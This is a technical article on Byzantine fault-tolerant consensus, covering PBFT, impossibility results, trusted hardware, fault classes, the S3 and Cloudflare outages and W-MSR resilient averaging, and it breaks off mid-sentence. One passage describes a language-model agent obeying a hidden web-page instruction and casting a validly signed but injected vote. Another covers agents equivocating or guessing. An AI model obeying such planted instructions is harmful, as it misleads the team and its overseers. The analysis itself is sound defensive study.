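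A team that expects messages to be on time, but isn't sure they will be, can use a protocol that tolerates more faults when they are than when they aren't. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) shows that this is possible if and only if the smaller number of faults plus twice the larger is less than n. For example, ten agents could tolerate four faults when messages are on time, but then only one when they aren't. An ordinary design for ten agents would tolerate three in either case.

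### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) used overlapping quorums to build a file server that could survive Byzantine faults. Their algorithm, PBFT, is a form of *state machine replication*, in which several computers run copies of one deterministic program and agree on the order of its inputs, so the copies stay identical. One copy, or replica, is the primary, which proposes the order, and the others are backups.

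With four replicas, at most one of them faulty, a request goes through three phases:

1. **Pre-prepare:** The primary gives the request a number, say 7, and sends the proposal to the backups.
2. **Prepare:** A backup that hasn't accepted a different request as number 7 from this primary tells everyone that it accepts this one. A replica counts as prepared when it has the primary's proposal and matching messages from two backups, which may include itself.
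3. **Commit:** Each prepared replica tells everyone that it is prepared. Once a replica has three of these messages, counting its own, it carries out the request as soon as it has finished all the lower-numbered ones.

The replicas send their results to the client that made the request. The client accepts a result when two replicas report it, because at least one of them is honest.

After the prepare phase, no honest replica can be prepared to run a different request as number 7 under the same primary, because the two quorums would share an honest replica. The commit phase protects against the primary failing. If replica A ran the request as soon as it was prepared and then lost its network connection, a new primary might have no record of the request and could give number 7 to another one, leaving A's copy different from the others. If A instead waits for three commit messages, at least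 two honest replicas must be prepared. A new primary must collect signed reports from three of the four replicas, so at least one report comes from one of those two. The new primary can't ignore that evidence, because it must forward the reports to the backups, which check its work.

The backups replace the primary if a request takes too long. The role rotates in a fixed order, so faulty replicas can't hold it more than f times in a row. The replicas double their waiting time after each failed attempt. PBFT is safe however late messages arrive, and it is live as long as delays don't grow faster than the waiting times forever.

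Castro and Liskov found that their replicated file server was only 3 percent slower in normal operation than a standard one without replicas. The software they measured didn't yet include the procedure for replacing a primary. Part of the speed came from avoiding signatures. Signing a message took 43 milliseconds on a computer of the time, while computing a *message authentication code* took about 10 microseconds. The sender computes this code with a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver can use it to check who sent the message, but can't prove this to a third party, since the receiver could have computed the code too. Castro and Liskov kept signatures for replacing the primary, when replicas have to show each other what they received earlier.

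Even a file server isn't perfectly deterministic. If each replica recorded the time of a change from its own clock, the copies would differ. In PBFT, the primary can propose a time for all the replicas to use, but they need a deterministic way to decide whether the proposal is acceptable. A team of language-model agents could likewise adopt one agent's text word for word, but a deterministic test of whether the text is good would be harder to find.

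### Why some timing assumption or randomness is necessary

PBFT relies on timing for liveness because a deterministic protocol has no alternative. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) proves that no deterministic asynchronous protocol can guarantee a decision if even one member might crash. This holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and only one member needs to decide eventually.

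The proof shows that an unlucky order of deliveries can keep the team undecided forever. First, some set of starting preferences must allow more than one outcome. Otherwise, as in the proof that f + 1 rounds are necessary, there would be a case where one agent's preference determined the outcome even if that agent crashed before telling anyone, which is impossible.

Next, suppose the outcome is still open but will be settled by which of two messages arrives first. If the messages are for different agents, the team ends up in the same state either way, so the order can't matter. If both are for the same agent, A, then A might crash before receiving them, so the others must be able to decide without it. But A might only be slow. It could then receive the messages in either order after the others had decided, and one of those orders would lead to the opposite decision, which is a contradiction.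 The outcome therefore can't depend on the order in either case. This means the network can always time the next delivery to leave the outcome open, and it can do this forever without losing any messages.

Fischer and colleagues mention two ways around the theorem. One is to assume more about timing, as partial synchrony does. The other is to let the agents make random choices and require only that they decide with probability 1, so a run that never ends is still possible but has probability zero. For example, some protocols use a shared random draw to choose whose proposal counts, and make the draw only after the proposals have been sent. An adversary that controls the network then doesn't know in advance whose messages to delay.

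### Hardware that prevents equivocation

Neither of these workarounds reduces the number of members a team needs. Special hardware can, by preventing a faulty member from equivocating. *Fides* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents an asynchronous protocol of this kind for replicated databases. Each replica has a trusted execution environment, a protected part of its processor that is meant to keep working correctly even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. This environment contains a counter that only goes up and ties each outgoing message to a unique counter value. A faulty replica can still lie or stay silent, but it can't send two different messages with the same counter value.

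If a faulty member can't tell different members different things, a team needs only 2f + 1 members to tolerate f faults. Five members can then tolerate two faults, which usually takes seven. A quorum is f + 1 members, and any two quorums share at least one. Even if that member is faulty, it can't tell the two quorums different things, so they can't approve conflicting proposals.

The smaller overlap creates a new problem for liveness. In earlier protocols of this type, each proposal refers to at least 2f + 1 proposals from the previous round. Fides requires only f + 1, so two sets of references might share only one honest replica. An adversary could delay that replica's messages indefinitely and stop the team from making progress. Xie and colleagues solve this by grouping rounds into longer cycles. They prove that three rounds per cycle are enough for liveness and that four let the team commit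 within a constant number of rounds on average.

Fides adds the assumption that one part of even a faulty member's machine remains trustworthy. In the prototype, this means trusting Intel's SGX technology. If an attacker could reset the counter or steal its key, a faulty replica could equivocate again, and 2f + 1 members would no longer be enough. The protocol also relies on the hardware for secrecy, because it generates the shared random draws there.

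### A valid signature on a bad message

A signature proves who sent a message, not that the message is true. Lamport and colleagues similarly note that a faulty sensor can provide meaningless readings. Their algorithms ensure only that all the processors use the same reading. In PBFT, a faulty client with a valid key can write garbage to a shared file, and every honest replica will store it. Castro and Liskov limit the damage by restricting what each client may do. If someone revokes a client's access, all honest replicas apply the change at the same point in the order of requests.

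The usual form of validity often gives little protection because it applies only when all honest members start with the same value. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* gives the example of a group trying to agree on a room's temperature. Honest thermometers differ slightly, so the group may settle on a reading from a corrupted one. Language-model agents that write their proposals in prose will hardly ever start with identical text, so this form of validity would rarely constrain what they decide.

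Suppose C reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to recommend the upgrade, and obeys it. Nobody has stolen C's key. C signs "upgrade" and sends the same message to everyone, so the signature is valid and there is no equivocation to detect. A trusted counter would also number the message correctly. Signatures let the team trace the recommendation back to C afterwards, but they give A and B no reason to doubt it at the time. If A and B also read the page and are fooled, the three agents form a quorum for the upgrade.

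## How much cheaper is it to tolerate milder faults?

A team needs at least ten members to withstand three that may do anything. If those three can only crash, seven members are enough on a network with unpredictable delays, and four are enough when messages always arrive on time. Most broken computers never do anything as elaborate as D's split vote, so working out which faults a team faces can reduce the number of members it needs.

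### From crashes to lies

Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, arrange faults in nested classes. These are the main ones, from mildest to most severe:

- A *crash* fault stops a member for good.
- An *omission* fault makes a member fail to send or receive some messages, although it otherwise follows the protocol. A crash is an omission fault that loses everything from some moment on.
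- A *timing* fault makes a member act too early, too late or never. An omission is a message that is late forever.
- A Byzantine fault can do any of these things, and can also produce false messages.

The table shows how many members a team needs to tolerate f faults of each kind. Most entries come from Dwork and colleagues. For synchronous timing faults, *Atomic broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1995) gives protocols that tolerate any number of them as long as the network stays connected.

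| Fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | f + 1, because survivors can tell who has stopped | 2f + 1, because two halves of a team could each think the other had crashed |
| Omission | f + 1, because honest members can relay what others missed | 2f + 1, for the same reason as with crashes |
| Timing | f + 1, because a deadline for each relay keeps a late message from splitting the team | 2f + 1, because a protocol that survives a slow network also survives a slow member |
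| Byzantine, with signatures | f + 1 for broadcast, because signatures expose conflicting orders; 2f + 1 for a vote, because they can't show which preferences are honest | 3f + 1, because proof of equivocation may arrive too late |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1, because a liar can blame an honest member | 3f + 1, because the synchronous limit still applies |

For the first three rows, validity requires only that the team choose a value that some member started with. Decentralized Thoughts (2025) shows that the omission entry also depends on allowing faulty members to decide differently from the rest. Suppose a team has two members. A wants to upgrade, B wants to wait, and B's connection loses every message in both directions. Each hears nothing, concludes that the other has crashed and follows its own preference. B is the faulty one, but neither B nor a customer who asks B what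 the team decided can tell. Preventing faulty members from deciding differently takes 2f + 1 members, even when messages are on time.

### Counting several kinds of fault at once

If every fault is treated as Byzantine, a team of six computers can tolerate only one fault, the same as a team of four. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, point out that the two extra computers make the team less reliable, because there are more machines that can break down. Yet six computers can survive more faults of some kinds than four can.

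Thambidurai and Park had proposed a way to take advantage of this by dividing faults into three classes according to what the other members see. An *asymmetric* fault can show different things to different members, as equivocation does. A *symmetric* fault gives everyone the same wrong value. A *benign* fault gives everyone something they can recognize as bad, such as no message or one that fails a format check. If a, s and b are the numbers of each, and the members relay what they heard for m rounds after the first message, the condition is:

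> n > 2a + 2s + b + m, where m is at least a

Suppose a team of ten agents has one asymmetric, two symmetric and two benign faults. With one round of relaying, the right-hand side is 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 9, which is less than ten, so the team can tolerate all five. If it had to treat every fault as Byzantine, it could tolerate only three.

Each benign fault adds one to the number of members needed, each symmetric fault adds two, and each asymmetric fault adds three, counting the extra round it requires. The others can leave a member with a benign fault out of the vote. A member with a symmetric fault tells everyone the same lie and stays in the vote, so the team needs another honest member to cancel it out. A member with an asymmetric fault tells different members different things, so the others must also compare what they received, and each round of comparison takes place among one fewer member.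 If a sender tells everyone the same thing, true or false, the receivers already agree on what it said. Lincoln and Rushby note that extra rounds are then harmful, since they give faulty members more chances to distort the message.

These classes don't exactly match the earlier ones. A member that crashes before sending anything has a benign fault, but one that crashes halfway through sending its messages has an asymmetric fault, because some members got its value and others got nothing. Tolerating this asymmetric fault still adds three to the number of members required, even though the faulty member never sent anything false.

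Thambidurai and Park also published an algorithm and a proof, but Lincoln and Rushby found that the algorithm fails with five processors. Suppose the sender's message is visibly corrupt and one of the four receivers is Byzantine. The three honest receivers each record an error and send "error" to the others. The Byzantine receiver sends each honest receiver a different ordinary value. The algorithm discards errors before counting votes, so each honest receiver is left with only the value from the Byzantine receiver, and they all adopt different values. Adding more honest receivers doesn't help, because the algorithm discards their reports too.

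The repair distinguishes "I got an error from you" from "I am reporting that someone else sent an error", and discards only the first. Lincoln and Rushby's earlier repair was also wrong, although they had written a convincing proof of it. They found a correct algorithm only once they had to satisfy a mechanical proof checker.

### When equivocation is cheaper than silence

Signatures can reverse the ranking. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, consider a partially synchronous team that signs its messages. It has t Byzantine members, d "deceitful" ones and q "benign" ones. The deceitful members send conflicting messages but otherwise follow the protocol. "Benign" has a broader meaning here than in Thambidurai and Park's model, covering any fault that never involves conflicting messages. Agreement is possible if and only if:

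> n > 3t + d + 2q

To derive this, suppose the team acts once h members approve a plan. The Byzantine and benign members may never answer, so h can be at most n − t − q. Any two groups of h members share at least 2h − n members, and this overlap must be greater than t + d, the number that might approve two conflicting plans. Some h satisfies both requirements exactly when n is greater than 3t + d + 2q.

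For ten agents with t = 1, d = 2 and q = 2, the right-hand side is again 9. Seven agents will answer, so h can be 7. Any two groups of seven share at least four agents, and at most three of those can equivocate.

| What the faulty member does | Cost without signatures, synchronous | Cost with signatures, partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 3 | 3 |
| Sends conflicting messages but otherwise follows the protocol | 3 | 1 |
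| Sends everyone the same wrong value | 2 | 2 |
| Sends nothing to anyone | 1 | 2 |

Equivocation becomes easier to tolerate because two conflicting signed messages prove that the sender is faulty, so the others can exclude it. Silence becomes harder to tolerate because the members no longer have a reliable deadline for detecting it. An equivocator adds only 1 to the required team size if it keeps taking part. One that sends conflicting messages and then goes silent counts as Byzantine and adds 3. For teams that can't prove equivocation, a fault that looks the same to everyone still takes fewer members to tolerate than one that looks different to different members.

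### Are Byzantine faults too rare to plan for?

Many engineers do not plan for Byzantine faults within a single company's systems because they do not expect one server to send false information to another. Two outages show that such faults can occur without malice.

On July 20, 2008, Amazon's storage service S3 stopped completing most requests. According to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008), S3's servers used a gossip protocol to exchange information about the system's state before passing on customers' requests. A handful of gossip messages each had a single wrong bit, which left them readable but false. The false information spread until many servers were spending almost all their time gossiping. Engineers had to stop all communication between servers, clear the system's state and start again. Error rates in the US returned to normal more than eight hours after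 the trouble began.

S3 already used checksums, short codes that reveal whether data has changed, to protect customers' files but not these messages. Amazon added checksums to the messages so that servers would reject corrupted ones. In Thambidurai and Park's terms, the checksum turns a corrupted message into a benign fault.

The second outage hit Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, on November 2, 2020. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes how a network switch partly failed for six minutes, disrupting traffic between two of the three servers in a cluster that ran Raft, a protocol designed to tolerate crashes. Server 1 could no longer reach the leader, server 3, but server 2 could reach both. Server 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, while server 2 kept voting for server 3. The cluster could not accept changes until the switch recovered.

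Two databases relied on the cluster to report that their main copies were healthy. When the reports stopped, the management software promoted backup copies, and a bug then made it rebuild all the other copies. One of the databases handled logins, and its promoted copy could not keep up alone. The disruption lasted six hours and 33 minutes, although the switch had recovered long before it ended.

Lianza and Snook first called this a Byzantine fault because the servers had conflicting views of who was available. In a postscript, they accept other specialists' correction that it was better described as an omission fault. No server had sent anything false. A reply on the site dotat.at explains that Raft as originally described can fail to settle on a leader when only some links are broken, but two additions fix this. A server must win a trial election before it can force a real one, and a leader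 that loses contact with the majority must step down. The first addition alone isn't enough, because a server whose vote a replacement needs could keep following the stranded leader.

The S3 outage is good evidence against ignoring false messages. Such errors may be extremely rare per message, but a handful were enough to make S3 fail. A month earlier, a faulty load balancer had damaged some Amazon customers' files, as Miller (2008) reported in *Amazon S3 Issues*. The Cloudflare outage is better evidence for taking omission faults seriously. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) studied 136 failures that resulted from broken network connections in 25 widely used systems and found that most had catastrophic effects such as lost data.

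Checksums would have stopped the false gossip, and a more careful crash-tolerant protocol could have handled the broken links, so neither outage shows that these companies should have run a full Byzantine protocol. Lianza and Snook argue that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that is hard to implement and debug. That seems right for machines with a single owner and familiar faults. But a checksum only detects later changes to a message, so if a server works out the wrong answer and then computes the checksum, the message still passes the check.

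### Where do language-model agents fit?

A language-model agent can produce a wrong answer in this way. Suppose D is now a language-model agent on the database team. Here are four ways it might fail.

D might time out. If its reply never comes, the fault is an omission, or a crash if D never replies again. If the reply arrives after the vote, it is a timing fault. All three faults fit the hierarchy well, and on a synchronous network they take few resources to tolerate as long as all the other agents miss the reply.

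D might lose an instruction, perhaps because the conversation has grown longer than the model can process at once. This resembles what Decentralized Thoughts (2024) calls a receive omission, in which a member misses a message and doesn't know it. But a member with an omission fault otherwise behaves correctly, whereas a language model may fill the gap with a guess. D may also lose only part of an instruction. If "upgrade after making a backup" becomes "upgrade", D has received a different order, and an algorithm built for omissions doesn't allow for that.

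D might confidently tell everyone that the new software is compatible with the database when it isn't. The nearest classical match is Barborak and colleagues' incorrect computation fault, a wrong result that looks the same to every observer. It is also a symmetric fault, so tolerating it should add two to the number of agents required. This assumes that there is a correct result to compare with and that D's mistake counts as a fault. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) argue that an agent that follows the voting protocol but endorses an invalid action fits none of Basilic's milder classes. It isn't deceitful, because it sends no conflicting messages, but it isn't benign either, because its vote can help pass a bad decision. Treating it as Byzantine is safe but doesn't distinguish an agent that attacks the protocol from one that is just wrong.

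Finally, D might tell A that the upgrade is safe and tell B that it is risky. This is equivocation, the fault that takes the most agents to tolerate when a team doesn't use signatures. In a conventional program it would suggest an attack or a serious malfunction, but a language model can do it just because A and B asked separately and it generated two different answers. Equivocation can also be difficult to prove. Basilic's rule for excluding members needs messages that plainly conflict, such as two proposals for the same round, but D's answers might be "safe with a backup" and "risky without one", which don't contradict each other.

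The larger difficulty is that one agent can fail in all four ways during the same task. Lincoln and Rushby's algorithm assumes that a processor's type of fault stays the same throughout a run, and they count a fault that changes type as arbitrary. By that rule, D adds three to the number of agents needed, even if most of its failures are timeouts.

The team can reduce this overhead by limiting what D can do. A shared message board would rule out equivocation in the vote. If the software rejects anything other than "upgrade" or "wait", a garbled reply becomes a benign fault. The software would still accept a well-formed vote for the wrong plan.

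## How can a network converge by ignoring its neighbors' most extreme values?

The database agents had to choose between upgrading and waiting, with no option in between. Many teams, however, only need to agree roughly on a number. If the thermometers in a cold store settle on values between 3.99 and 4.01 degrees, the cooling system can use any of them. In a simple method for such tasks, each agent repeatedly discards its neighbors' highest and lowest numbers and averages the rest with its own.

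### Approximate agreement

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied groups whose members start with arbitrary real numbers. In *approximate agreement*, the honest agents' results must lie within a small chosen distance of each other, and between the lowest and highest numbers that honest agents started with. In a group of thermometers, for example, a corrupted one can't pull the results above the warmest honest reading. Unlike the usual form of validity, the second requirement restricts the outcome even when the honest agents start with different numbers.

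Accepting approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of agents needed. Lamport and colleagues showed that n must still be at least 3f + 1 even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. But it does help in asynchronous systems with faults. Deterministic protocols can't guarantee exact agreement there, but Dolev and colleagues found algorithms that reach approximate agreement. The two results don't conflict, because rounding can't turn approximate agreement into exact agreement. Two agents at 0.499 and 0.501 would round to opposite plans.

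### One stubborn agent

Dolev and colleagues assumed that every agent could message every other, but robots, sensors and vehicles often can't. A drone may be in radio contact with only the few nearest drones and know nothing about the rest of the network. Engineers therefore like methods that use only neighbors' values. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) mentions uses such as connected cars, power grids and robot swarms for search and rescue.

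The standard method is plain averaging. In each round, every agent sends its current value to its neighbors, then replaces it with a weighted average of its own value and theirs. Robots can use this to agree on a direction of travel. If nobody is faulty and the links don't change, the values converge as long as at least one agent's value can reach everyone, directly or through others.

But a single faulty agent can control the value the others converge to. Suppose that A, B and C hold the values 10, 20 and 30, that all four agents are linked, and that D is faulty and always sends 100. With equal weights, A, B and C all move to 40 after one round, higher than any honest agent's starting value. They move to 55 in the next round, and after 20 rounds they are within 0.3 of 100. D could draw them to any other number by sending it every round, without equivocating or knowing anything about the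 network.

### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyzed a small change to plain averaging that prevents this. They call it W-MSR, short for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced". In each round, every honest agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbors' current values and sorts them.
2. If at least f of them are higher than its own value, it discards the f highest. If fewer than f are higher, it discards all of those. It then does the same with the values lower than its own.
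3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and whatever is left. This is its new value.

The older MSR algorithms always discard the f highest and f lowest values, even if these include the agent's own. W-MSR keeps the agent's own value because it is the only one the agent knows is genuine.

Suppose D now equivocates, sending 100 to A and C and 0 to B. With f = 1 and equal weights, one round goes like this:

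| Agent | Own value | Received from honest agents | Received from D | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20, 30 | 100 | 100 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 10, 30 | 0 | 0, 30 | 10, 20 | 15 |
| C | 30 | 10, 20 | 100 | 10, 100 | 20, 30 | 25 |

The honest values ran from 10 to 30 and now run from 15 to 25, so their range has halved and stayed within the original one. The filter did this without identifying D as the liar, and B discarded C's honest value along with D's false one.

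An honest agent's value always stays within the honest range, whatever the network's structure. Suppose A keeps a value from a faulty neighbor D that is higher than A's own. A must then have discarded f other values at least as high. At most f of A's neighbors are faulty, including D, so at least one discarded value came from an honest agent. D's value is therefore no higher than that agent's value. The same reasoning applies to low values.

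### Two groups that never agree

The filter can also stop the agents from converging. Pirani and colleagues describe a network of two groups in which each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. Suppose each group has four honest agents, and one group starts at 0 and the other at 1. With f = 1, every agent receives three values that match its own and one that doesn't, which it discards, so the groups stay at 0 and 1.

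This network's connectivity is 4, since splitting it would mean removing at least four agents. Dolev's theorem requires a connectivity of only 3 to tolerate one fault, so these eight agents could agree by sending messages along several separate routes and comparing the copies. But they would need to know the routes and do much more computing than with W-MSR, in which agents know only their neighbors' latest values. LeBlanc and colleagues show more generally that W-MSR can fail in networks that meet Dolev's requirement. With f = 2, for example, it can fail in a network of eight agents with a connectivity of 5.

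### Robust networks

The two groups got stuck because no agent had enough neighbors in the other group. An agent may discard f values from outside its group, so it needs at least f + 1 outside neighbors to be sure of keeping one of their values. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network *r-robust* if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbors outside that group. The network formed by the two groups of four is only 1-robust. A network in which every agent is linked to every other is the most robust possible. With n agents, it is r-robust for r equal to half of n, rounded up.

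This property isn't always enough, because the only agent in a group with enough outside neighbors might be faulty. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of a 3-robust network containing two groups, each with just one member that has three outside neighbors. When f = 2, both of those members can be faulty, and if they never change their values, they can keep the two groups from converging on a common value.

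They therefore define a stricter property. A network is *(r, s)-robust* if at least one of these holds for any two disjoint non-empty groups:

- Every member of one of the groups has at least r neighbors outside that group.
- At least s members of the two groups combined have at least r neighbors outside their own group.

If s is f + 1, at least one of those s members must be honest.

Which property a team needs depends on what the attackers can do and where they are. Attackers that broadcast by radio send all their neighbors the same value. LeBlanc and colleagues call them "malicious" and reserve "Byzantine" for attackers that can also equivocate, as they can over private links. In an *f-total* attack, at most f agents in the whole network are faulty. In an *f-local* attack, at most f of any honest agent's neighbors are faulty, so a large network may contain many more than f. The table shows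 when W-MSR guarantees that the honest agents converge:

| What attackers can do | f-total attack | f-local attack |
|---|---|---|
| Send every neighbor the same value | If and only if the network is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust | If the network is (2f + 1)-robust, and only if it is (f + 1)-robust |
| Equivocate | If and only if the honest agents and the links among them form an (f + 1)-robust network | If and only if the honest agents and the links among them form an (f + 1)-robust network |

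A designer doesn't know which agents will be faulty, so the conditions in the bottom row have to hold for every possible set of faulty agents. A (2f + 1)-robust network always satisfies them, because removing up to f of each agent's neighbors lowers the robustness by at most f. Such a network is therefore sufficient in all four cases, but it isn't always necessary. The four agents in the worked example form a network that is 2-robust but not 3-robust, and they can still tolerate D because the three honest agents form a 2-robust network among themselves.

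Equivocation can keep a team of three from converging. Suppose A is at 0, B is at 10, D is faulty and f = 1. If D keeps sending 0 to A and 10 to B, each sees D agree with it and discards the other's value, so neither moves. If D has to send both the same number, at least one of them moves toward the other, whatever that number is.

In a fully connected network, these conditions reduce to familiar limits. The network needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f agents that equivocate. If the attackers can't equivocate, 2f + 1 agents are enough, the same number as when trusted hardware prevents equivocation.

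*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) verifies W-MSR and its convergence conditions with Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

### The exact condition for any simple algorithm

*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) proves that no cleverer way of combining the values would work in less robust networks if the attackers can equivocate. The result covers every algorithm in which an agent's new value depends only on its current value and the ones it has just received, and in which the honest range never widens.

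Set aside any group F of up to f agents, which may be empty. Divide the rest into groups L, C and R, where L and R have at least one member each. An algorithm of this kind exists if and only if, for every such division, at least one of these is true:

- Some member of L receives values from at least f + 1 agents in C and R.
- Some member of R receives values from at least f + 1 agents in L and C.

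To see why this is necessary, suppose both are false for some division. Let everyone in L start at 0, everyone in R at 1 and everyone in C somewhere between. The agents in F are faulty and send L values below 0 and R values above 1. A member of L then receives at most f values below its own and at most f above it, and it can't tell whether the low or the high ones are false. It mustn't go below 0 in the first case or above 0 in the second, because no honest agent would have a value there, so it stays at 0. Everyone in R stays at 1 for the same reason, and the agents never converge.

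The condition is also sufficient, because trimming and averaging works whenever it holds. Divide the honest agents into those above and below the middle of their range. The condition ensures that one of these halves can influence the other, because some agent in the other half has at least f + 1 neighbors across the divide. It can't discard all of their influence, so it moves toward them by at least some minimum fraction. It can then help to influence others in its half. If this process reaches every honest agent within k rounds, the width of the honest range after those rounds is at most

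> 1 − αᵏ/2

times what it was before, where α is the smallest weight that any agent gives to a value it keeps.

In the four-agent example, α is 1/3 and k is 1, so the range must shrink by at least a sixth in each round. In the round above, it shrank by half. The guarantee is much weaker in sparse networks, where influence takes longer to spread. If α is 1/5 and k is 4, the guaranteed minimum reduction is only 0.08 percent every four rounds.

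Vaidya and colleagues also derive two simpler requirements. There must be more than 3f agents, and if f is at least 1, every agent must receive values from at least 2f + 1 others. A network can meet both and still fail to converge. For example, eight agents could be linked like the corners of a cube. Each agent has three neighbors, the minimum for f = 1, but an agent on the top face has only one neighbor on the bottom face. The two faces can get stuck on different values, just as the two groups of four did. One design that works has a core of 2f + 1 agents all linked to each other, with every other agent linked to each member of the core.

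In an asynchronous network, an agent must proceed without hearing from f of its neighbors, since they may never answer. The f + 1 in the condition then becomes 2f + 1, and n must be more than 5f, so tolerating one fault takes six agents instead of four. More complex asynchronous algorithms still need only n > 3f.

### Where the honest agents end up

The honest agents converge on a value within their original range, but it may not be their average. In the four-agent example, the honest average is 20. If D sends everyone 100 in every round, W-MSR with equal weights brings A, B and C to 25. If D sends everyone 30 instead, they end up at about 25.8. The less extreme value moves them further from the average because the filter doesn't always discard it. Anand and Pappas warned of the same tactic when they tested a filter on language-model agents.

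LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 agents in which the agent with the most neighbors was malicious. When the other agents used plain averaging, it easily pushed their values outside their initial range of 0 to 1. With W-MSR, their values stayed within that range and they reached agreement. The malicious agent could still have brought them to any value in the range by starting at that value and never changing it.

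No algorithm can fully prevent this kind of influence. As Pirani and colleagues explain, a faulty agent can lie about its starting value and then follow every rule. Only that agent knows what the value should have been, so no other agent can detect the lie or correct the average for it. The possible harm depends on how far apart the honest agents' values are. An attacker can do little harm if honest thermometers read between 3.9 and 4.1 degrees, but if honest estimates of a project's cost run from one million to ten million dollars, a result within that range could still be off by millions.

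### Choosing f

Somebody has to choose f in advance, and setting it too low or too high causes problems. If f is 1 but two faulty agents both send 100, each honest agent discards only one of the false values and averages in the other.

If f is too high, honest agents ignore each other. Suppose four fully linked honest agents start at 10, 20, 30 and 40, and f is 2. The agent at 20 hears one lower value and two higher ones, and discards all three. The agent at 30 also discards everything it hears. The agent at 10 gradually moves to 20, and the agent at 40 moves to 30, so the team ends up permanently split between 20 and 30. Anand and Pappas's experiment set f to the actual number of hostile agents, which a real team wouldn't know.

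The f-local conditions allow the total number of faulty agents to grow with the network, as long as they are spread out. This assumption may be reasonable for random breakdowns, but an attacker who chooses which agents to corrupt can pick several neighbors of the same honest agent.

A team whose network isn't robust enough can use a different rule. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) examines Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics, in which each agent gives some weight to its starting value in every round. The agents may never fully agree, but their error is always bounded. In a simulation where each agent had three neighbors and two agents were malicious, this rule outperformed W-MSR.

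### Building a robust network

Checking whether a network is robust enough can be very slow. The obvious method examines every pair of disjoint groups, which means about 2.4 million pairs for 14 agents and about 100 trillion for 30. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, note that the problem is coNP-complete. A single bad pair shows that a network isn't robust enough, but nobody knows an efficient way to rule out bad pairs in every network.

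Building a robust network is easier. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an r-robust network stays r-robust if each new agent listens to at least r existing ones. Five fully linked agents form a 3-robust network, which is enough for f = 1. A designer could extend it to 300 agents by linking each new agent to three existing ones, for a total of 895 links. Usevitch and Panagou arrange the agents in a circle and let each one listen to the k agents before it. However many agents there are, this network is r-robust for r equal to half of k, rounded up, so listening to five others gives 3-robustness.

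Much higher robustness requires far more links. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, found the fewest links a network of n agents needs to be as robust as possible. A network of 300 agents can be at most 150-robust. Linking every pair of agents achieves this with 44,850 links, but their design needs 33,601, about a quarter fewer.

Using fewer links can reduce the number of faults a network tolerates, even if it stays 150-robust. In the network with fewer links, half the agents have only 150 neighbors. Each agent needs 2f + 1 neighbors to tolerate f equivocating agents, so this network can tolerate at most 74, while the fully linked one can tolerate 99. Lee and Panagou also give the fewest links that make a network (150, 150)-robust, which lets it tolerate 149 attackers that can't equivocate. That takes 44,775 links, only 75 fewer than linking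 every pair of agents.

Losing a single link can prevent agreement in these minimal networks. Lee and Panagou simulated networks of nine and ten agents, with two agents in each sending 100 to some agents and −100 to others. The honest agents reached agreement, but failed to once a single link was removed.

Agents can also manage with fewer links if they pass on their neighbors' values. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) extends W-MSR to use values from agents several links away, and shows that this lowers the connectivity required. In the two groups of four, for example, each agent could hear from all four members of the other group instead of one. However, values from farther away may arrive later, and a faulty agent can alter the values it passes on.

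With W-MSR, the honest agents also converge when the network is robust only some of the time, as long as a sufficiently robust set of links keeps recurring with limited gaps. When LeBlanc and colleagues repeated their simulation with about half the links missing in nine rounds out of ten, the honest agents took longer but still agreed. This is useful for moving robots, which go in and out of each other's range.

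### Positions and other lists of numbers

A robot's position on a map is two numbers, so positions have no obvious order from lowest to highest. If the agents run W-MSR on each coordinate separately, each coordinate will stay within its honest range, but the combination might not be sensible. Suppose three honest agents are dividing a budget among three projects, and each proposes giving all of it to a different one. The honest range for every project is 0 to 100 percent, so the filter would allow a plan that gives 100 percent of the budget to each project.

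A stricter goal is for the agents to end up inside the *convex hull* of the honest agents' values, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For three positions on a map, the hull is a triangle, and for the three budget proposals, it contains only plans that add up to 100 percent. In the method Pirani and colleagues describe, each agent looks for a *safe point*, a point that lies inside the honest agents' convex hull no matter which f of the values are false. The agent then moves its own value partway toward that point and repeats.

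Safe points are harder to find as the number of coordinates grows. Suppose an agent has three values and one may be false. If the values are single numbers, the middle one is always within the range of the honest values, because it is either honest itself or lies between two honest values. If the values are positions at the corners of a triangle, the two honest ones could be at the ends of any side. A point guaranteed to be safe would have to lie on all three sides, and no such point exists.

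With d coordinates, guaranteeing a safe point in the interior of the hull takes at least

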